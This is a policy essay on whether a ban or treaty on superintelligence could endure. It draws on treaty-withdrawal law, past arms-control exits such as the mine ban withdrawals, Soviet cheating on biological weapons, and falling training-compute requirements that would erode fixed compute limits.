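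These cases are also a biased sample, because governments rarely ban things that most people badly want. The bans that do get enacted therefore tend to be ones with a reasonable chance of lasting. Advanced AI may be something most people badly want, in which case Prohibition, which was unusual in banning something so popular, may be a better guide than the more numerous successes.

Memory may create a bias in the other direction. People remember Prohibition because it produced gangsters and a dramatic repeal, but they seldom think about bans that worked. Few people now know that governments banned white phosphorus in matches in the early twentieth century because it destroyed factory workers' jaws. Manufacturers had a safer substitute, and later generations had little reason to demand the old matches.

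Swiss voters added a ban on absinthe, a strong spirit that many people blamed for madness and violence, to their constitution in 1908. The ban took effect in 1910, stayed in the constitution until a general revision at the end of the century, and continued as an ordinary law until 2005. Some people distilled absinthe illegally throughout. The ban lasted nearly seven times as long as American Prohibition, probably because it covered only one drink and most drinkers could still buy wine, beer or another spirit.

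## How states have left arms control treaties

A ban in one country would offer little protection if another country built superintelligence, so supporters of a ban usually want a treaty as well. States rarely leave treaties, and they leave security treaties less often than many other kinds. But most arms control treaties let a member leave lawfully after a few months' notice. Governments that left have usually said that a rival was cheating or had never joined, and members of an AI treaty could easily make the same complaint.

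### The law of leaving a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the basic rules for leaving a treaty. A state may leave if the treaty allows it or if all the other members agree. If the treaty doesn't mention leaving, Article 56 bars members from doing so unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that relies on one of those exceptions must give at least 12 months' notice. A serious breach by one member can also entitle the others to suspend or end the treaty. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes allow a state to leave, though lawyers read that rule narrowly.

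Most withdrawal clauses require only notice. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) reports that these notices are generally two or three paragraphs long and give no reasons. Arms control treaties tend to require more. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a supreme-interests clause, which required a departing state to give six months' notice and describe to the other side the "extraordinary events" it believed threatened its supreme interests. But the lawyer Abram Chayes pointed out at the time that the departing state alone judged whether the events were extraordinary, related to the treaty, and a threat to its supreme interests. A supreme-interests clause therefore requires a state to explain its withdrawal, but no court or council has the power to reject the explanation.

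Notice periods for leaving arms control treaties are short. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made it permanent in 1995, but any of them can still leave with three months' notice. The Biological Weapons Convention also requires three months, and the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions require six. Under the last two, a state that is at war when its notice period ends must stay until the war is over.

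Helfer stresses that leaving a treaty is different from breaking it. A state that follows the withdrawal procedure acts lawfully, so the other members cannot punish it under the treaty. But it has to announce that it is leaving, and it loses its vote and its access to the treaty's meetings and inspections.

### Who decides at home

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify who can end one. When President Carter decided to end a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979 without settling the question, and four of the nine justices thought it was a political matter for the president and Congress to resolve. Presidents have since left several treaties without asking Congress, though *Revisiting Goldwater v. Carter* argues that both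 branches should have to agree.

In 2019 Congress tried to slow any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty by requiring the government to warn it 120 days before giving notice. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* explains that the Justice Department considered such limits unconstitutional because it thought only the president could end a treaty. President Trump gave notice in 2020 without waiting the 120 days.

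In December 2023 Congress went further and prohibited the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. This was the first statute to bar a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty*. Nobody has tested it in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* suggests that judges might be less willing to avoid ruling on a withdrawal than they were in 1979, because a president who left would be defying a statute.

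Congress could attach a similar rule to an AI treaty. Without one, a president could probably withdraw the United States from the treaty without Congress's approval, while an ordinary statute banning superintelligence would stay in force until Congress repealed it. The statute could therefore protect the ban better against a president who opposed it.

### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a member through withdrawal. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the war.

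Later studies got different totals because they counted different things. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* found 572 withdrawals among 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010, but left out cases where states withdrew together by agreement. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* found more than 4,800 in a century of registered treaties. States left security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Withdrawals peaked during global upheavals such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War, which is discouraging for an AI treaty that would have to last through several such periods.

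Leaving an international organization is also uncommon. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 488 exits since 1914 and describes them as often temporary. According to Good Authority's *Good to know*, that total includes 101 suspensions, and withdrawals have not risen over the last 10 to 15 years.

Even these low rates are a concern for an AI treaty, which could tolerate few departures. In the last five years of Helfer's data, withdrawals came to about 0.7% of all ratifications up to that point, or 0.14% a year. If ten countries could build superintelligence and each independently had a 0.14% chance of leaving each year, the chance that all ten would still be members after 50 years would be 0.9986 to the power of 500, or about 50%.

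The true figure could be much better or worse. Many withdrawals in the data are routine, as when a foreign ministry withdraws from obsolete labour conventions, and many treaties give nobody a strong reason to leave. One departure also makes others more likely. Von Borzyskowski found that organizations usually survive withdrawals, though losing a founding member can hasten their end. An organization can recover when a member leaves and later returns, but an AI treaty might not if that member built superintelligence while it was out.

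States that leave a treaty lose some cooperation from its other members. Schmidt compared how often countries joined new agreements with a state before and after it left a treaty. Members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that state over the next seven years, while outsiders did not react the same way. The effect was larger when the withdrawal was prominent or harmful to the other members. Leaving an AI treaty would be both, so the effect might be well above average. It would still have to be very large to deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage.

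### Withdrawals since 2002

| Treaty | Who left | Notice and exit | Main stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | United States | December 2001, June 2002 | Missile threats from terrorists and hostile states | The treaty ended, and the US deployed interceptors in 2004 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea | January 2003, effective a day later by its own account | American hostility and pressure from nuclear inspectors | First nuclear test in 2006, then UN sanctions |
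| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | United States | February 2019, August 2019 | A Russian missile that broke the treaty | The US tested a formerly banned missile 16 days later |
| Open Skies Treaty | United States | May 2020, November 2020 | Russian restrictions on flights | Russia left in December 2021 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Lithuania | September 2024, March 2025 | The threat from Russia | Poland considered leaving too |
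| Mine Ban Treaty | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland | June to August 2025, December 2025 to February 2026 | The threat from Russia | Several plan to produce mines again |

The ABM Treaty barred both superpowers from building nationwide missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. The United States withdrew because it wanted to build such defences against countries that had never been parties to the treaty, not because Russia had violated it. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that had never come into force. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued President Bush over the withdrawal, but a court dismissed their case.

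In March 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it ran out. Ten years later, it announced that it was leaving and said it needed only one more day of notice. Other members never agreed on whether this was valid, and the country is still technically listed as a party, according to News Central's *Global Arms Control Under Threat, Countries Abandon Treaties*. The legal dispute made little practical difference because North Korea had run a reactor and built a plutonium extraction plant while it was a member, so it already had much of what it needed for a bomb.

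The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying such a missile, which Russia denied. American officials also worried about China, which had many of these missiles and had never been bound by the treaty. The United States left the treaty and tested its own missile soon afterwards. It could do this so quickly because the treaty allowed research, which had been under way since 2017. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles but dropped that promise in 2025.

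Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to observe military forces. After the United States left, Russia worried that America's allies would keep passing photographs from the flights to the United States, and left as well. More than 30 members remained, but the two most important were gone.

Lithuania, the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention, left because it thought it could no longer safely go without a weapon that its opponent had. Like most other governments that have left arms control treaties, it did not claim to have found that the banned weapon was harmless. An AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on getting every capable country to join and convincing each of them that the others were complying.

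### The mine ban exits

The Mine Ban Treaty had seemed one of the more successful weapons bans. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, agreeing not to use, make, store or transfer mines that explode when a person comes near. By 2025 it had 166 members, though Russia, China and the United States had never joined. The number of countries making such mines had fallen from dozens to about a dozen, according to *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (Wareham and Lodenius, 2025).

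Finland and Poland waited until 2012 to join the mine ban treaty because they wanted to be sure that they could defend themselves without mines. Finland finished destroying its million mines in 2015, and Poland destroyed more than a million by 2016. They also had access to substitutes, such as a munition developed by the Finnish company Insta, which the treaty allows because a soldier has to press a button to detonate it.

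Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed their calculations, and substitutes for mines that had seemed adequate in 2012 no longer did. Dense minefields helped Russia stop Ukraine's counteroffensive the next year, according to ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, from the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's reversal above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war. It also mentions political changes in Finland and the United States, as well as Finland's population and economy.

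On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Two weeks later, Finland's prime minister announced that Finland also intended to leave. All five parliaments approved withdrawal through a process that Human Rights Watch described as formal but rushed (*Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025).

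The Baltic states gave notice together on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Estonia's notice cited "exceptional circumstances" caused by Russia's war. Finland said it needed the mines for its defence in a "deteriorated security environment" (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Poland's exit, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026), eleven months after the ministers' statement.

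The rule against leaving during a war seems to have encouraged the Baltic states, Finland and Poland to leave before one. According to ICDS, they left while they still lawfully could. Ukraine had joined the treaty in 2005, but after the invasion it used mines and accepted more from the United States. It could not lawfully leave while it was fighting, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the circumstances when Ukraine joined. ICDS finds this hard to accept, because the treaty is meant to restrict mines in war. The other members rejected the suspension in December.

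The diplomatic response was mostly verbal. A hundred and one Nobel laureates, including the former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, warned against leaving. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the members' annual meeting expressed "regret", and that New Zealand, also speaking for four Latin American countries, thought this too weak. The withdrawing states were also less isolated than they might have been, because in the same month US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a looser American policy on using mines.

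Rebuilding an arsenal takes longer than leaving a treaty. Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* that Finland plans to build a million mines and restart domestic production. The mines will cost about €100 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026). Finland expects its mine forces to be fully operational by the end of 2027, about two and a half years after it gave notice of withdrawal. Most of that delay comes from Finland having destroyed its old mines and stopped making new ones, and only a fifth comes from the six-month notice period.

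The treaty still causes Finland some trouble through its allies. Sweden interprets its own obligations so strictly that its soldiers cannot plan or operate alongside Finnish mines, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). This is a mild form of functional entrenchment, but it came too late to stop Finland from leaving.

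The mine ban went more than 26 years without losing a member, and about 160 countries remain. That is a good record compared with national constitutions, half of which last no more than 19 years. But the countries that left were among those with the most reason to want mines, while many that stayed have no hostile neighbour and give up little by complying. An AI treaty could also keep nearly all its members and still fail because the few able to build superintelligence had left.

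### New START and Iran

A treaty can also end without any state leaving it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (The Strategist, *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but never formally withdrew.

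The United States and Russia reportedly had an informal understanding to avoid drastic steps for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep New START's limits for longer, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, no treaty had replaced New START and talks had not begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is far from agreeing on a numerical limit.

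Still, some effects of these treaties have outlasted them. The Soviet Union had more than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and the United States more than 20,000. By March 2025 Russia had 5,459 and the United States 5,177, according to estimates in PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia* (2025). Either country could now add warheads lawfully, but rebuilding the old arsenals would take many years.

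Iran was still in the NPT in late November 2026, but its politicians were openly discussing withdrawal. In September a member of parliament submitted an urgent bill to leave, arguing that after two rounds of attacks on Iran, membership brought only harm. On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass such a law quickly, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

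Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports that another member of that committee, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said senior officials had ruled out leaving. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even discussing withdrawal in parliament could bring further harm. His reasoning shows a weakness in notice periods, which warn a state's enemies while it is still vulnerable. A government that expects an attack therefore has a reason to build the weapon secretly before giving notice.

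### Members that stayed and cheated

No state has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and has nearly 190 members, but this record overstates how well the ban has held. The Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate the treaty, was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

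The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice, but it saw no reason to. Helfer wonders why any government would leave a treaty publicly if it could cheat privately with little risk of discovery. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly kept its weapons while remaining a member. Leaving would have alarmed the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons programme in 1969 and might have restarted it.

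The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and no state has left it either. Its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, kept some of its weapons secret and used sarin again in 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) mentions the common criticism that arms control does little to restrain America's adversaries and too much to restrain American forces. The Soviet programme is good evidence for the first half of that criticism.

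Most members of these two conventions seem to comply, partly because germs and gas are hard to control and of limited use to a modern army. Such treaties are easy to keep for the same reason as bans on human cloning. But the fact that no state has left either convention should count for little when estimating how long an AI treaty would work, because a superintelligence treaty might keep every member and still fail if one of them had a hidden data center.

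### What six months would allow

Miotti's draft AI treaty has a supreme-interests clause much like the ABM Treaty's and requires the same six months' notice. Almost any development in AI could qualify as an extraordinary event. A government could cite a rival's suspected cheating, a breakthrough in a country outside the treaty, or a military defeat that it blamed on falling behind.

During those six months, the state would still be bound by the limit of 10²⁴ operations on training an AI system, but it could prepare to exceed that limit once it left. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. If the state already had a data center with 100,000 of these chips, it could perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and pass the treaty's limit about seven hours after the exit took effect.

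If the state cheated by starting training on the day it gave notice, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations before its withdrawal took effect, roughly 600 times the limit. A state without such a data center might have time to build one. In 2024, xAI set up 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. But xAI could buy its chips from Nvidia, and a country that had to make its own would need years to build the chip factories.

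Nobody knows whether any of this would produce superintelligence. A long ban on research might leave the departing state without the methods it needed, and the amount of computing power is only a rough guide to what a system can do. But the state would not need to build superintelligence within six months if it could get far enough ahead that the others could not stop it or catch up. The others might leave too, rather than wait to find out whether it would succeed.

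The notice period would therefore be useful mainly as a warning. The other members could respond by offering concessions, imposing sanctions, threatening force or preparing their own projects. Six months is short for any of these, and because the draft requires a members' conference only once a year, a notice could begin and expire between two meetings. The draft also does not rule out North Korea's manoeuvre, in which a state gives notice, suspends it on the last day, and keeps the option of leaving almost immediately.

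Drafters could fix both problems by requiring an emergency meeting and making a suspended notice void. A longer notice period would help less than it seems, because a state in a hurry might ignore it. Finland's experience suggests that limiting what members own would be a better safeguard. A state with only a few thousand advanced chips would need to buy or make many more before it could train a dangerous system, whatever the treaty's notice period. This limit would have a major drawback, since the same chips run useful and permitted AI.

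### Would a treaty without an exit hold better?

If Miotti had left out the withdrawal clause, members would probably have no right to leave under the Vienna Convention. But states have left, or tried to leave, agreements that had no such clause. The Soviet Union and its allies quit the World Health Organization around 1950, Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and North Korea tried to leave a human rights treaty in 1997. Helfer notes that all these states came back within a few years and went along with the pretence that they had never left.

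Supporters of a treaty without an exit could count that as a success, since the rule survived and the members returned. But the departures did little lasting harm, which might not be true of a few years spent building superintelligence. Under the Vienna Convention, a government determined to leave could also accuse another member of a serious breach or, as Ukraine did, claim a fundamental change of circumstances. The second claim would be weak, because the drafters of an AI treaty would plainly have foreseen that AI might become more powerful and more tempting.

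The effect of withdrawal clauses on membership is harder to judge. Helfer argues that they encourage more states to join and to accept stricter obligations, because a state can leave if the bargain turns out badly. But members may invest less in a treaty that their partners can abandon, and a ban on leaving would deter states that were never serious from joining. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes the same tension in nuclear arms control, where negotiators want lasting reductions but also need agreements that their legislatures will approve.

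There is some evidence that strict terms deter states less than one might expect. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that tougher inspection did not shrink the membership of arms control treaties. They are cautious about applying this to AI, since companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules. Accepting inspection also differs from accepting a ban on leaving. A government may accept inspectors because they watch its rivals too, but a ban on leaving would bind it even if inspectors found a rival cheating.

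The United States and China would probably not join an AI treaty that they could never lawfully leave, and a treaty without them would do little. The mine ban's wartime rule suggests that even partly restricting withdrawal can backfire, by pushing out members who expect to need it. A treaty with no exit could also tempt a frightened government to cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did even though it could have withdrawn. Secret cheating would be worse for the other members than open withdrawal, because they would get no warning.

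A more promising approach would be to let states withdraw, but slowly. For example, the treaty could require a departing state to hand over its advanced chips, or to let inspectors stay for several years, before its obligations ended. Governments would resist such terms, and one determined to leave might refuse to carry them out. But refusing would be a clear breach that inspectors could report at once, and the other members could respond before the state had trained anything.

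## Whether a ban would still work as AI gets cheaper to build

A ban could stop working even if its text stayed the same and no country left the treaty. Building a given AI system takes less computing each year, so a fixed limit on computing covers fewer and fewer dangerous systems. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, restricting research that reduces the computing needed, or defining the ban by what a system can do. All three would give officials wide discretion, which they could also use to weaken the ban.

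### How fast training gets cheaper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability, and then modelled each system's ability, *C*, as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much ability extra computing adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for the same ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

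That figure is very uncertain. Estimates across the three Llama families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. Barnett (2026) cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold in *The Closing Window*. The sixtyfold figure matches a post titled *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which drew objections that the estimate was too high.

Small experiments suggest that the computation needed for training is falling more slowly. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of the public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. In experiments using up to 10¹⁹ operations, they found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

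Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December and said people tend to overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A law that banned only training above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of these models, and an inspector who estimated a model's training compute from its abilities would often have guessed too high.

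Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures OpenAI published on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. This loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Extra computing power could explain part of the speedup, so the figures don't show that efficiency itself is improving seven times faster, but they are a reason not to treat sixfold as an upper limit.

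### A worked example: Miotti's limits

Miotti's draft treaty would ban AI above 10²⁴ operations and regulate it above 10²¹. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes slightly more than 10²⁴ operations today, so the treaty would prohibit it. If the computing needed falls sixfold each year, it will drop below the upper limit almost at once and reach about 5 × 10²¹ operations after three years. After just under four years, neither limit will cover the ability.

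The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Needed after three years | Years to fall below 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small models | 1.5 × 10²³ | 10.8 |
| 3-fold | Barnett, low end | 3.7 × 10²² | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.9 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.1 |
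| 60-fold | Barnett, high end | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 |

Even at the slowest rate, a fixed limit stops working within 11 years, well short of the median lifespan of a constitution. The American bill has the same problem, because its pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. If the number of operations needed falls sixfold a year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would no longer be covered in about 15 months.

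If the computation needed to build a given system falls sixfold a year, each yearly review in Miotti's draft would have to cut the upper limit to a sixth to keep banning the same systems. At that rate, if states had adopted the 10²⁴ limit in late 2023 and never lowered it, developers could now stay under it while building systems that would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ operations then. Another 2023 proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, conceded that computing limits might become unviable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper.

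Cheaper chips let more people afford the operations a system needs, without changing how many it needs. Renting enough chips for 10²⁴ operations costs roughly a million dollars. If each year the same ability needs one-sixth as many operations and chips deliver 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, that ability would cost about $2,000 after three years.

### Would a ban slow the research?

These calculations assume that research continues at its recent pace, but a ban would take away some of the money and large computers that researchers use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much that would matter. He estimated how much computing the original researchers had needed for 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited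 to the computing used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips.

Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow this research dramatically. The count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so it understates how much computing the research used. But researchers under a cap would also waste less computing. The computing used for a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the median could reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

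There are two other reasons to expect a larger effect. The first, which Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, is that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. In an invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times more efficient at 10²⁵. Developers who could never train large models would miss most of that gain. The same pattern may also explain why Patel and Han's small experiments showed such slow progress. The second reason is that some cheap models are good because they learned from the outputs of expensive ones, a method called distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. A ban on new expensive models would cut off that source of improvement.

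A fall of two- or threefold a year under a ban therefore seems more likely than sixfold, though nobody has tested this. Even at that slower rate, a fixed limit would not hold permanently. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training computing held constant, better methods alone would raise abilities by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with the actual rate of 0.55 for the most capable models. By that estimate, freezing training computing without restricting research would remove less than half of current progress.

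AI that can do research could make a ban lose its effect faster. Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year ago, AP (2026) reports, citing an analysis by the evaluation group METR. Most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, according to Reason's account of the same analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot fully check these findings. If the analysis is right, developers could still use existing models to speed up their research under a ban that stopped only large training runs, so a ban would last longer if it were adopted before such models existed.

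Barnett therefore thinks governments would have to restrict research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also classes progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, which makes a ban unusually vulnerable to a temporary lapse. If one government let the research restrictions lapse for four years and the next restored them, the law would be the same as before, but people would know how to build the forbidden system with less computing power.

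### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Some critics of a long pause argue that only a global police state could maintain one for more than a few decades. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, so physics doesn't require intelligence to use much power. On one estimate of how much computing the brain does, developers could eventually train human-level AI with only about 10²⁴ operations, which is the same as Miotti's limit. Chips would also get cheaper. If their prices kept halving every two or three years, a ban that made them about ten times more expensive would offset roughly a decade of price declines.

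As AI gets cheaper to build, governments would have to stop individuals and small groups as well as large companies. Much of the research needs only modest experiments and a published paper, so stopping it would mean policing what most people regard as free speech. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, and governments have not managed to eliminate tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards.

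The main reply is that governments could monitor chips instead of people. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow groups of more than 16 H100 chips only at monitored sites (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). Inspectors would check that nobody used the chips for banned training, but people could keep using existing AI. This would not require monitoring everyone, though it would burden companies and some universities.

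That reply works well at first. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains, however, the same chips could produce an equivalent system in about 50 days. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually people's gaming computers. Barnett accepts that limits on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough.

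Developers might also link many small, permitted groups of chips over the internet. Barnett lists possible responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored groups, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies. The last two would bring a ban somewhat closer to the surveillance its critics predict.

Whether the chip controls can last therefore depends on the research restrictions. Scher and colleagues would verify these partly through interviews and whistleblowers. That may be feasible while few people can advance the frontier, since a secret project would struggle to hire them unnoticed. But states that keep inspectors out of military data centers may also keep them out of classified research programs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) adds that governments rarely try to monitor algorithm research, largely because of political and practical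 obstacles. And if data has contributed more than model design, as Patel and Han found, the restrictions might have to cover how people collect and filter text.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is lower than on the current course. The policing argument seems much stronger against a permanent ban than against one lasting ten or twenty years. Supporters of a permanent ban would need nearly all the relevant research to stop everywhere, or would have to accept steadily more intrusive enforcement.

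### Defining the ban by what AI can do

A definition based on ability would not become outdated just because training got cheaper. Miotti's draft includes one alongside its limits on computing power, and the British and American bills also define superintelligence by ability. The difficulty is deciding which systems meet the definition, preferably before anyone builds them.

Miotti defines human-level AI as AI with human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". The definition doesn't specify how many tasks count as a wide variety or which humans the AI should be compared with. A prosecutor could therefore argue that current models already meet it, and a developer could answer that they still fail at tasks most office workers can do.

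The American bill tries to act earlier by banning systems with "precursor" traits, so Reason objects that it would already cover current models. The bill's sponsors have said these models can hack into computers as well as automate AI research, and both are listed traits. Lawyers could argue about whether METR's estimate of doubled speed meets the bill's test of "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill would cover a system that automates the research however little time it saved. Reason also points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly designing better AI) only once and never defines it.

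Supporters could reply that the ban is broad on purpose. A law that applied only once a system could overpower humanity would apply too late, and a model that speeds up research may be dangerous because of what it helps to build. This is a good reason to ban precursors, but the wording would still be a problem. Officials who enforced it literally might have to shut down much of the industry. If they didn't, companies would learn from the start that the law would not be enforced as written, and a later administration could exempt more systems without appearing to change policy.

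Relying on tests is another weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. If it fails a test afterwards, it may be too late, because developers routinely make many copies of a model during training and no known method can prove to another country that they have deleted every one.

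A statistical warning system could help regulators decide when to look more closely. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months. But when the pace had not changed, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. That error rate might be acceptable for ordering an inspection, but not for imprisoning someone.

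OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Gains from better algorithms would count toward such a limit, because it measures the result of training instead of the computing used. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A developer could stop pretraining at the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much more capable.

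### The power to revise a ban

An ordinary ban stays in force if a legislature does nothing, so its defenders only have to block a repeal. But if a ban sets a fixed computing limit, the banned systems gradually become legal as they take less computing to build. Opponents can then weaken the ban just by stopping the legislature from lowering the limit. Constitutional protection could make this worse, because if lowering the limit required an amendment, 13 American states could block it.

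This is why drafters usually make the limit easier to revise. The agency in Miotti's draft could raise or lower the limits. Until the agency existed, the yearly conference would do this, but the articles on revision don't specify what majority could change the upper limit. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a veto so that the rules can change quickly, and they would begin with a council of the United States and China. That arrangement would also let the two governments loosen the ban if both came to want more powerful AI.

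Officials could also weaken the ban without changing its numerical limit. They could count only the first stage of training, treat one long training run as several short ones, or exempt systems labelled as scientific tools. If the ban defined prohibited systems by their abilities, officials could change which humans the AI is compared with or make the tests harder. Some of these changes might be justified, since a rule written in 2026 will contain mistakes, but outsiders would struggle to tell a correction from an attempt to weaken the ban.

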